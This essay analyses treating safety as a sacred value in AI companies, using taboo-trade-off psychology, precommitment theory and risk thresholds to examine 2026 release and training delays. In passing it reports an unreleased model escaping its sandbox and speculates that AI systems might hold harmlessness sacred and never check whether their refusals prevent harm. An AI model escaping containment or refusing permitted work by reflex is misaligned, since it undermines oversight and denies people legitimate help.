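# Safety as a Sacred Value in AI Companies: What It Does to Decisions about Trade-offs

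## What a sacred value is and why the question arises for AI companies

A sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members think it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods. Psychologists use the idea to explain why people who haggle over a car refuse to name a price for a child or a vote. Some people in and around AI companies treat safety in much the same way, and hold that no amount of money or speed should count against it. These companies repeatedly face choices in which safety and money conflict, so it matters in practice whether this attitude helps a company resist commercial pressure or damages its reasoning.

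One such choice arises when a company has finished a new model and could release it on Monday, but its safety team asks for six more weeks to test whether the model would help someone build a weapon or would work around its users' instructions. A rival will probably release its own model within days. By waiting, the company will lose revenue and perhaps its lead. If it is publicly traded and a competitor releases a more powerful chatbot first, stock analysts could also consider the company that waited "slow and too safe", even if its leaders believe they made the right call, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*.

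The same conflict arises over staff and computing power, over customers, and over training itself, and there were cases of each in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Earlier in the year, the company refused a demand from the Trump administration to remove guardrails from its models, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI halted its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least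 the six weeks in the example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no incident had prompted it, in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### Why comparing can be wrong in itself

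*The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues (2000), defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as "possessing infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mixing with secular values, which are ordinary goods of limited worth. A sacred value need not be religious. The paper's examples include faith in God, racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. More important for a company, the ban covers comparison, which makes it stricter than a ban on sale. Under it, someone who considers an offer for her vote has done something wrong even if she turns the offer down.

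This idea rests on a distinction between two ways in which things can resist comparison. Apples and oranges are hard to compare, but shoppers do it every week without shame. In other cases, comparing things damages one of them, or as Tetlock and colleagues put it, "To compare is to destroy." Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability. For example, a father who calculates what his daughter is worth in cash fails as a father by doing so, whatever figure he reaches.

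They predicted from this that the longer observers believe a decision-maker weighed a sacred value against money, the angrier they will be with him, even if he finally chooses the sacred value. An experiment about a hospital administrator supported this prediction. In the example, staff who hold safety sacred should therefore judge a chief executive more harshly if he spends a week modeling the lost revenue before granting the six weeks than if he grants them immediately. This gives managers in such a company a reason to avoid the calculation, even though it might have shown that three weeks were enough or that the tests needed ten.

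### Where the taboo comes from

People accept trading money for a sofa but are offended by trading money for a child's life. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explained the difference with a theory that people organize their social relationships by four models. Under communal sharing, members of a group draw on what the group has and keep no accounts. Under authority ranking, people are expected to obey those ranked above them. Under equality matching, people keep favors and turns even, as in a car pool. Under market pricing, they use ratios such as prices, wages and rates of return.

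A trade-off is taboo when someone uses the rules of one model to value something that belongs under another. A grown son who asks his mother for the check after Thanksgiving dinner has applied market pricing to communal sharing, and she will be hurt or think he is joking. In a restaurant, the same request is normal. Fiske and Tetlock thought the strength of the reaction depends on how far the move goes and in which direction. They ranked the models from communal sharing at the top, through authority ranking and equality matching, to market pricing at the bottom. They expected moves down the ranking to offend more than moves up it, and the move from communal sharing all the way to market pricing to offend most. They offered this as a tendency, with exceptions in some cultures.

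Protection from an AI catastrophe fits the communal model well. Fiske and Tetlock include national defense and police protection among the goods that a community shares without distinction, and they count a duty to preserve other people from harm among the communal precepts that most Americans take for granted. Choosing a release date to maximize revenue is market pricing. A company that bases how much protection people get on revenue therefore moves that decision all the way from the communal model to market pricing.

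But the theory does not determine which model applies to a new thing. Cultures settle that, and Fiske and Tetlock named new technology and new institutions among the causes that unsettle it. An engineer who thinks of a safety failure as a product defect, with an expected cost in refunds and lawsuits, is already using market pricing and will see no taboo in the six weeks. A manager who waits for a regulator's permission is using authority ranking. A company that will slow down only when its rivals do is asking for equality matching. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found roughly this position in Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale in October, that either the whole industry should slow the frontier or no company should. A month later the company announced its training delay without waiting for the others. Colleagues who agree on how large the danger is can thus quarrel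 bitterly over a release date because they disagree about what kind of thing safety is.

Fiske and Tetlock also expected decision-makers to lean toward the model under which they must later justify themselves, so a board with active shareholders would lean toward the market model. Anthropic acquired such shareholders on November 19, 2026, when it completed a share sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). A director who held safety sacred in the strict sense would consider this balancing forbidden, because it requires comparing safety with shareholders' interests.

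### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

A routine trade-off is a choice between two secular values, such as whether to spend a month of engineers' time on making a chatbot faster or on making it cheaper to run. No one objects to calculating the answer. A taboo trade-off weighs a sacred value against a secular one. For anyone who holds safety sacred, weighing the six weeks of testing against the revenue is a taboo trade-off. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values. Suppose a company could remove detailed knowledge about viruses from its model. This would protect people from anyone who wanted to use that knowledge to make a weapon, but it would also slow researchers who use the model to develop vaccines, so lives are at stake either way. Tetlock and colleagues expected people to respect a leader who deliberates at length over such a choice.

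The same choice can often be described in more than one of these ways, and the description affects how people react. Tetlock (2003) reported in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who react with outrage to a taboo trade-off often go along with it once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. In the example, the company could easily present the early release as a scheduling matter, or as a safety measure on the grounds that a less careful developer will set the pace if it waits. Amodei (2026) used an argument of this second kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* against stopping AI development altogether, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may well be right. Some choices are tragic, and the reframing misleads only when the second sacred value is there for show, though it is seldom possible to tell from the wording alone whether it is.

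### What a sacred value is not

A sacred value is easy to mistake for a very heavy weight. Suppose a company scores each option by

V = M + w × S

where M is the money the option brings, S is the safety it brings, and w is the money the company would give up for one unit of safety. Let a unit of S be a fall of one in a thousand in the chance of a catastrophe, and let w be $5 billion (the numbers are invented). The company will then accept a delay that buys one unit if the delay costs $4 billion, and refuse it at $6 billion. A larger w raises the price at which the company gives way, but a price always exists. Only an infinite w removes it, and an infinite w has an awkward consequence. Any gain in safety, however tiny, would then outweigh any sum of money, so the company would always test for another week and would never release anything, since, in Amodei's words, "we can never reduce risks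 to precisely zero". People who hold safety sacred and still work at a company that sells models must be stopping somewhere. They may agree on a standard of "safe enough" and put only that beyond price, or they may avoid looking at the small risks that remain.

A company can adopt a fixed limit, a rule that forbids an act whatever its benefits in a given case, without holding anything sacred. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve future ones. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, which would bar a company from using a new model internally, except for safety tests, for a set number of days. The number might start at ten and rise to ninety, and an auditor could lift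 the bar in an emergency. People would choose the number by weighing benefits and drawbacks, not because they held it sacred, and then agree not to weigh them again in each case. Anthropic's six-week training delay leaves more to case-by-case judgment. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

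Strong moral conviction also differs from holding a value sacred, because a person can believe fiercely that safety matters and still weigh it against other goods. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that turning toward safety would have a cost and would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). He may hold that view with great conviction, but he made the comparison openly, and someone who held safety sacred would have balked at that. The psychologist Jonathan Baron describes something closer to a sacred value, which he calls a protected value: one that a person says must not be traded for any amount of anything else. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues treat the two ideas as parts of one line of research. However, an interviewer can find a protected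 value by questioning one person, whereas a sacred value shows in how a community treats people who ask what it could be traded for.

Asking for reasons helps to tell these attitudes apart. Bryan Caplan's blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes studies in which 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets in human organs and in adoption. The researchers wanted to know whether people were simply averse to such markets or objected because of what they believed the markets would do. One could similarly ask an employee who opposes the early release whether she would still object if she knew that six more weeks of tests would find nothing. If she would not, her objection was about risk, but if she is offended by the question, she is closer to holding safety sacred.

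### Four readings of what sacred treatment does

On a hopeful reading, treating safety as sacred protects it. The company refuses before it calculates the trade-off, so it never considers a clever argument for a one-time exception. One would expect such a company to forgo money, and to keep doing so when its rivals do not. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and the refusal that angered the Pentagon may be another example. These cases are weaker evidence of sacred treatment than they look, because a company that gave safety a heavy but finite weight would also have accepted those losses.

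Treating safety as sacred may also distort a company's decisions. In that case, sincere staff who are not allowed to make comparisons cannot ask which test would improve safety most per week, so the company misjudges risks or wastes effort. The signs would include missing estimates, money spent on the hazards that stir the most feeling, and delays that nobody can connect to a smaller danger. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly objects that in public policy, an assumption about long-term risk becomes a constraint on every other choice, when it should be one outcome among several to promote or avoid. That criticism is about governments more than release dates, but it describes the same fault.

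A value that no one is allowed to question is useful to people with something to gain, so companies may treat safety as sacred to excuse decisions that serve their own interests. If so, we would expect them to argue from safety most forcefully when the safe course also suits them, for instance in keeping a model's design secret, and to stop when it would cost real money. The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* uses the word "align-washing" for companies that market their safety work to look responsible and escape stricter rules. Anthropic's training delay drew the same suspicion within hours. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Records of how Anthropic used its computers could show whether this was so, but outsiders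 do not have them.

Last, treating safety as sacred may change nothing. Tetlock and colleagues allowed for this in a footnote to their definition, noting that a community's declared sacred values are stated preferences, which its actual choices may contradict. The company would then keep to the value while that required little sacrifice, drop it as the sacrifice grew, and end up acting like a company that never used such language. *Why AI safety should be for profit* takes roughly this view of business in general. It argues that companies act on safety because of lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff, and rarely because of ethics. The best test is a promise that requires more sacrifice over time, such as Anthropic's earlier commitment to stop training or release if required safeguards were not in place.

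More than one reading can be true of the same company. A value might hold against small temptations and give way to large ones, or it might lead a company to forgo a great deal of money for very little safety. The six-week training delay fits all four readings. Anthropic gave up time in a close race, the delay may add little safety, it may have been convenient, and a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford it. Choosing between the readings would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without the sacred value.

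No controlled study of AI companies on this question seems to exist, and one would be hard to run. Few companies train the most advanced models, they differ in ownership and leadership as well as values, and they make their hardest choices in private. Much of what the public learns comes from executives, whose accounts should be treated with caution. Fiske and Tetlock argue that people whose jobs force taboo trade-offs on them tend to blur the trade-off, put it off or pass it to someone else, because being open about it draws the most anger. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from psychology experiments and from other kinds of organizations. Psychologists can present volunteers with taboo trade-offs and vary one detail at a time. Hospitals, conservation agencies and factories have dealt for decades with values that their staff would rather not put a price on, and outsiders can check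 the results using counts of deaths, species and accidents.

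## Theories of when refusing to weigh a value helps and when it harms

Several economists and philosophers have described circumstances in which people do better by removing one of their own options. This conflicts with the usual assumption in economics that an extra option cannot hurt anyone, because people can ignore options they dislike. On that assumption, a company that refuses even to work out what six weeks of testing would cost gives up information and gains nothing. Other writers have asked what happens when a value takes absolute priority even though almost every act carries some risk, and their answers count against treating safety as sacred.

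### Binding oneself in advance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options. If a buyer can show that he cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller may have to accept that price. Schelling later applied the idea to people who bargain with themselves. He described a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing to their drug use, which the clinic would send if a random test came back positive. A doctor, for example, might address his letter to his licensing board. He would then face far worse consequences for a relapse, as he intended when he wrote the letter.

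This is precommitment, restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. The philosopher Jon Elster's standard example, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will make him steer for the rocks, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax.

Precommitment suits a company that can predict when its judgment will go wrong. In a quiet month, its leaders might agree that six weeks of testing are worth the lost revenue. On the Friday before a rival's release, the same people with the same facts may give the revenue more weight. A fixed limit adopted in the quiet month protects the earlier judgment, but it also stops them from acting on anything they have learned since, such as a faster test that finds the same faults. The leaders may not be able to tell whether they have learned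 something or are giving in to temptation, because people under temptation also believe they have found a new reason.

A company also lacks a crew like Ulysses's to keep it bound, since it can rewrite its own policy. Elster grew more cautious about the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he pointed out that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Founders who write a safety rule may likewise be binding later executives and shareholders.

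Robert Frank, another economist, suggested in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve the same purpose as the rope. Suppose a man owns a $200 briefcase, and taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who expects him to weigh the cost will steal it, but one who knows that he flies into rages and would sue at any cost will leave it alone, so the man keeps his briefcase and rarely has to go to court.

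A sacred value might bind a company in this way. If engineers would resign in disgust over a broken safety rule, an executive who wants an exception risks losing them, and an investor who knows this may never ask for one. Much of the benefit would then be invisible, because it would consist of proposals that nobody made. Frank's argument requires that other people can recognize the emotion and that it is hard to fake. A history of expensive refusals is harder to fake than a statement of values on a website. The man also cannot turn off his anger when it is useless. If a stranger who doesn't know about his temper steals the briefcase, the man will still spend $300 to recover $200. Engineers who would revolt over a reckless exception might also revolt over a sensible one, such as dropping a test that has never found anything.

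### When asking the price already does damage

For Schelling, Elster and Frank, refusing to calculate is a means to some other end. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a different reason for it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he developed the idea of constitutive incommensurability that Tetlock and colleagues later adopted. In Raz's view, a man who would give up a friend for the right sum is incapable of friendship, because part of being a friend is not regarding the friendship as something to exchange for money. Such a man may still reason perfectly well, and Raz did not call him irrational.

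Whether this applies to an AI company depends on its role. Car buyers know that manufacturers consider the cost of a stronger door, and they do not feel betrayed. But a company that asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology claims a role more like a guardian's. People have reason to want a guardian who is not working out what he would accept in exchange for their safety, and a leaked memo that named a price could end their trust even if the price were enormous.

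Still, Raz's argument is about what refusal expresses, and doesn't show that refusal makes anyone safer. A father who would never put a price on his daughter may still drive her without a seat belt. Raz also recognized that people refuse less than they seem to. Many people will take a well-paid job that keeps them away from their spouse for a month, yet would be insulted if a stranger offered them the same money to stay away. A company could similarly accept some risk to the public with every model it sells, yet be sincerely offended if asked how much risk it accepts for how much revenue. This would fit the view that treating a value as sacred changes only what people are willing to say.

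### Refusing to open the envelope

In "Identity, Morals, and Taboos" (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained why someone might rationally refuse even to learn a price. They assumed that people are unsure of their own values and infer them partly from their past actions. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works.

A woman owns something that is worth v to her, such as a family farm. At the moment she has a good sense of v, but she knows that the feeling will fade and that she will later remember only her actions. A buyer hands her a sealed envelope containing an offer, which is equally likely to be any sum from 0 to 100. Opening it costs nothing and she may turn the offer down. If the offer P is above v, she can accept and gain P − v, and otherwise she gains nothing. On average, opening the envelope is therefore worth

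W(v) = (100 − v)² / 200.

Opening the envelope is worth only 2 to her if she cares deeply about the farm (v is 80), but 32 if she cares little (v is 20). People who care little have more to gain by looking, so having looked is evidence of caring little. Suppose that thinking of herself as someone who cares little would make her worse off by 10. She then leaves the envelope closed if v is 80, giving up 2 to avoid losing 10, but opens it if v is 20. If she later remembers leaving it closed, she will correctly conclude that the farm mattered to her. But if that thought would make her worse off by 40, she would leave the envelope closed in both cases, and she could not tell from her refusal how much she had cared.

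The argument depends on why the later belief is valuable, and Bénabou and Tirole allowed for two reasons. One is comfort, because it is pleasant to believe that one has something precious. The other is willpower, because someone who believes that the farm matters will keep repairing it on days when she would rather not. If comfort is the only reason, the taboo is a waste on average. Someone who reasons correctly and thinks better of herself for refusing to look at offers must also think worse of herself for looking. These two effects cancel out, but she still loses the good offers she never saw. Bénabou and Tirole also described a treadmill, on which people who have more of a valued asset work harder to keep believing in it and can end up worse off. If the belief supports willpower, the taboo can be worth the missed offers.

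Their model applies fairly naturally to companies, where even more is forgotten than by an individual because staff leave. New managers infer what the company cares about from its past decisions. If the board once asked how much revenue would justify skipping a test, its successors may conclude that some amount would. Refusing to ask could therefore benefit even a board that would have rejected any figure. Whether that benefit outweighs the lost information depends on whether believing in the company's devotion to safety leads employees to stop unsafe releases or only makes them feel better about working there.

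### Absolute priority when nothing is certain

Suppose a company adopts a rule that it must never cause a catastrophe, whatever the benefit. Nobody can know for certain whether a given release will cause one, so the rule must specify how to handle probabilities. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to do this and finds a fault in each. If the rule forbids every act with any chance of causing a catastrophe, the company can never release anything, just as with an infinite weight on safety. If it forbids only acts certain to cause one, it will almost never apply. If it forbids only acts whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as a 1% chance, the small risks it allows can add up.

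The first instruction fails even in a careful form. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) examines a method that scores each act on two scales instead of giving death an infinite weight. The first scale measures expected deaths. The second measures everything else and counts only when two acts tie on the first. With this method, a doctor can choose correctly between drugs that have a 20% and a 1% chance of killing the patient, whereas an infinite weight on death would make both drugs equally bad. But the method would also rule out driving to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache if the drive added a one-in-10-million chance that someone would die. For an AI company using this method, revenue and even benefits to users could decide between two release dates only if both dates carried exactly the same risk, which would hardly ever happen.

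*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises the problem with a threshold through a case of two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. His morality permits him to shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person, and he does not know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose, using invented percentages, that he may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5%, and that each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. He may then shoot each skier considered separately, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%.

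Risks from separate releases can add up in the same way. If a company accepts any release with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and makes 20 releases with an independent 0.9% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 16.5%. Each release passes, but the company would have rejected a single release with that combined risk. A company that weighed expected losses would avoid this inconsistency, because it would count 20 such risks as about 20 times as bad as one.

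Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds by arguing that the marksman faces two choices and should judge each one separately. Tarsney admits that this has a strange consequence. If the marksman's only options were to kill both skiers with one bullet or spare both, he would face one choice and would have to spare them, even though he would be allowed to shoot them one at a time. Tarsney also imagines someone who takes a thousand separate 1% risks of killing an innocent person, each time to save ten others. This person is 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person.

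One could instead limit total risk by giving each person a lifetime budget. Tarsney finds it implausible that an act could be wrong for one person and right for another merely because the first had used more of her budget. The idea seems less odd for a company, which could cap the combined risk of a year's releases. But its managers would then have to divide the budget among releases, and they could hardly do that without comparing benefits, which the sacred value was supposed to prevent.

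It is also hard to say where a threshold should be. Tarsney derives one from a modest principle, that nobody should choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose a man wants to go to a ball game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as better than any pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any loss. The principle requires him to paint if the chance that he promised is at least one half. Below one half it does not, because the game then gives him a better chance of an outcome at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken. One half would be far too lax a threshold for a catastrophe, and Tarsney grants that it also seems too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. Worse harms could have stricter thresholds, but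 he notes that considering both the probability and the seriousness of a harm pushes people back toward weighing one value against another.

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations with some help from decision theory. As Smith explains the proposal, the decision-maker ignores any outcome that is improbable enough, and the cutoff may depend on the stakes and on how much time and money are available. That flexibility is reasonable for a person in an emergency, but in an AI company it could let commercial pressure back into the decision, because the absolute rule was meant to hold even when time is short before a rival's release.

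Smith points out that the answer can also depend on how people count outcomes. Suppose ten pills in a pile of 10 million contain poison and the rest cure headaches, and someone giving a friend a pill ignores any risk below one in 5 million. If she counts poisoning as a single outcome, its chance is one in a million and she must take it seriously. But if she counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million and she may ignore all ten. A company could likewise ignore biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model by treating them as separate risks that each fall below its limit. Smith proposes ignoring risks because they are abnormal rather than improbable. This may work for pills and car journeys, but nobody has much experience of what is normal for a new kind of AI model.

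An absolute rule works better when people can tell whether they are obeying it. Huemer observes that refusing all risk of breaking a rule is more plausible when many acts have no chance of breaking it. "Never release a model without running these tests" is close to such a rule, because managers usually know whether they ran the tests. This rule sets a fixed limit on the company's conduct, but it does not give safety itself infinite importance.

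### Seeing sacred things from a distance

*Sacred values of future AIs* summarizes the economist Robin Hanson's theory of why people would think badly about the things they value most. Hanson combines the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that the sacred binds groups together with a psychological theory that people think about distant things in simple, idealized terms and about near things in practical detail. A sick person sees her treatment up close and notices its side effects and cost, while a healthy friend sees it from afar as care and hope, so they may well disagree. If both see it from afar, they can agree and feel united, but neither is examining the details. Treating something as sacred therefore reverses people's usual, sensible habit of paying most attention to detail when a decision is important to them.

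Hanson's favorite example is medicine. The United States spends 18% of its gross domestic product on it, and he cites randomized trials in which people who received more medical care were no healthier. He thinks few people want to know whether the last part of the spending does any good, because finding out would require measuring and pricing something sacred. He has collected 62 features of things people treat as sacred, including a preference for rules over goals that can be partly met, more concern with effort than with results, and a reluctance to change anything until there is a crisis.

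In an AI company, the safety team and the sales team might disagree about any particular test but agree that safety comes first, and this agreement would keep them united as long as nobody asked what it implied for the test. Hanson's theory suggests that treating safety as sacred would distort such a company's decisions, leading it to count its safety researchers and hours of testing but measure much less carefully how far they lowered the risk. But the theory is hard to test against the cases that inspired it, because Hanson gathered the features first and then looked for an explanation that fit them. Overspending on medicine also has more ordinary explanations, such as insurance that hides prices from patients. Safety is difficult to measure, so poor measurement would show that a company held it sacred only if the company had a usable measure and avoided it. In what it calls a very speculative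 extension, the essay suggests that AI systems might come to hold helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty sacred in order to coordinate with one another, and then never check whether their refusals prevented any harm.

### Twenty launches

A hypothetical example can show what the choice between a fixed limit and case-by-case judgment depends on. Suppose a company is considering 20 launches. Sixteen are safe and would each gain the company 5, and 4 are unsafe and would each lose it 100, but nobody knows in advance which are which. A fixed limit blocks all 4 unsafe launches and mistakenly blocks 6 safe ones. The company makes the other 10 launches and gains 50.

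With case-by-case judgment, the company makes all 16 safe launches and gains 80, but it wrongly passes a share m of the unsafe ones, which costs 4 × 100 × m. Its net gain is 80 − 400m. The fixed limit does better if

50 > 80 − 400m, or m > 7.5%.

Leaders who rely on judgment therefore have to stop at least 92.5% of the unsafe launches to match a crude rule that blocks more than a third of the safe ones. The argument for precommitment is that leaders who can do this in a quiet month may not manage it when a rival is about to release.

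The calculation so far assumes that the limit stops every unsafe launch. In practice, a limit gives people who want to launch a reason to shade the measurements until the model appears to fall on the permitted side, and Anthropic's risk assessments came under such pressure while its pause commitment was in force. Suppose that shading lets a share s of the unsafe launches past the limit. The limit then yields 50 − 400s, and it does better than judgment only if m, the share that judgment lets through, exceeds s by more than 7.5 percentage points. If judgment passes 15% of the unsafe launches and shading lets 10% past the limit, the company gains 20 with judgment and only 10 with the limit. If shading lets more than 12.5% past, the company would do better to launch nothing than to rely on the limit.

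More generally, suppose the limit blocks b safe launches and each unsafe launch causes a loss of L. The limit does better if m − s is greater than 5b / 4L. The table gives this break-even difference in percentage points.

| Loss from each unsafe launch | 2 safe launches blocked | 6 safe launches blocked | 12 safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
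| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Holding safety sacred could affect all of these quantities. Engineers who would be ashamed to distort a safety measurement would keep s low. But if nobody may say openly that a delay costs too much, someone who thinks so may adjust the measurement instead, and s will rise. The number of safe launches blocked may also gradually rise, because no one is allowed to complain about it. These effects oppose each other, and theory alone is not enough to determine which is larger.

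The example treats a blocked launch as lost, when most companies would fix the model and try again a few weeks later. It ignores rivals and anything the company might learn from one launch about the next. It also adds up gains and losses as if the company could always carry on, although a catastrophe might end the launches. A real company would struggle to estimate m or s, because it would record an unsafe launch that caused no visible harm as a success, and if it abandoned a blocked model, nobody would find out whether the model was safe.

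It is also not obvious whose losses to count. A company that thinks only of its own lawsuits and lost customers might put the loss from an unsafe launch at 20, while the people exposed to the danger would put it at 1,000. If the limit blocks 6 safe launches, the company will want it only if judgment lets through at least 37.5 percentage points more of the unsafe launches than the limit does. The people exposed would want the limit if the difference were at least 0.75 percentage points.

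## Experiments on taboo trade-offs

A taboo on weighing safety against money may protect a company or mislead it, depending partly on how people react to the weighing. If observers punish a manager merely for calculating what a delay costs, managers will learn to avoid the calculation or hide it. If people who call a value absolute give it up as soon as they are asked a hard question about it, the taboo will not restrain them for long. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with short written stories about hospitals, forests and peace deals.

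### Robert, Johnny and a million dollars

Some people don't share the taboo against buying and selling certain things. Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from political groups on campus and asked for their reactions to two lists of purchases. One list had five ordinary items, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and the other had nine that the researchers classed as taboo, including votes, organs for transplant, adoption rights and a stand-in to serve one's prison sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The 12 libertarians, a small sample, hardly minded either list, while the socialists disliked even the ordinary purchases more than other students did. An AI company that hires both free-market enthusiasts and people who joined to prevent a catastrophe would probably find both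 reactions among its staff.

In a second experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages resources at a large hospital. In half the versions, Robert could pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the other half, the hospital had one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and a six-year-old boy who was also dying. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after much thought. Participants then learned what he chose and rated the decision. The table gives their average outrage, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

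| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1,000,000 and saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on other needs, and Johnny dies | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Gives the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Gives the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Robert's long deliberation raised average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 when he was weighing a life against money, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when he was weighing one life against another. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted both results.

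Most of the rise in average outrage in the taboo versions came from the Robert who saved Johnny, whose score more than doubled if he had thought for a long time. For the Robert who let Johnny die, the difference between 5.14 and 5.71 was too small to be statistically reliable, although participants were more willing to dismiss him, punish him or end a friendship with him if he had thought for a long time than in any other version. Long thought therefore did the most damage to the reputation of someone who then did the right thing. Even so, he fared far better than the Robert who quickly let Johnny die, and he provoked about as much outrage as the Roberts who had to choose between two boys.

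Participants also rated how willing they would be to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Those who read about a taboo trade-off were more willing if Robert had thought for a long time (5.33) than if he had decided quickly (4.46), even when he saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, and suggest that a close decision left readers worried about how the next one would go. Employees of an AI company who learned that a safety test had nearly been dropped to meet a sales target might also put extra effort into safety work. However, the researchers recorded only what people said they would do, and employees who volunteer after a scare may not choose the work that reduces risk most.

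### Whether long thought really does the damage

In the story about Robert, the quick decision was also easy and the slow one was also difficult. To separate speed from difficulty, Spälti (2020), in *How Decision-Making Processes Shape Both Our Choices and Our Reputations*, told participants only whether the decision had taken a long time. She gave the story and several new ones to 571 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and to 843 Americans online. She also added ordinary choices for comparison, such as whether the hospital should replace an old scanner.

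How long the person took to decide mattered much less in Spälti's studies. On a 7-point scale where higher scores meant a worse opinion of the decision, students rated choosing the sacred value over money 1.75 if the person was slow and 1.59 if quick, and Americans rated it 1.96 and 1.81. The gap between slow and quick decisions was almost two points in the original experiment. When the person chose the money, speed made practically no difference to the students' ratings (5.74 if slow, 5.73 if quick). Decision time added less than one percentage point to the explained variation in ratings. For ratings of the decision, the choice itself added 60 points among the students and 48 among the Americans.

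Participants judged character by how long someone took to decide. In the taboo stories, the students' morality ratings, out of 7, averaged 5.21 for someone who made the right choice slowly and 5.63 for someone who made it quickly. The Americans showed a similar gap. In the tragic stories, taking longer did not consistently improve participants' opinions. The Americans thought slightly less of someone who chose quickly between two lives, but the students did not.

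People inferred doubt and difficulty from a slow decision, and Spälti tested whether they would react more strongly if told about the decision-maker's inner conflict directly. In a further experiment with 871 people in Britain, she told some of them that he had doubts, found the choice difficult or put a lot of effort into it. This lowered his ratings for morality and warmth no more than a slow decision did. Overall, signs of inner conflict lowered his morality rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, while choosing the money lowered it by about 2.9. Spälti tested each clue separately, so a story that combined them, as the original one did, could still have a larger effect.

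Observers may read hesitation this way because a truly absolute value ought to make a decision easy. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argued that people who rule out a trade-off have little left to decide, even if the subject upsets them. In two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion did follow different patterns. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, found that observers took speed as a sign of certainty, so they gave particularly high praise to people who quickly did the right thing and blamed people who quickly did the wrong thing more than those who hesitated. This agrees with the results for the Robert story when he saves Johnny, but not when he lets Johnny die, where thinking for a long time, if anything, made participants angrier with him.

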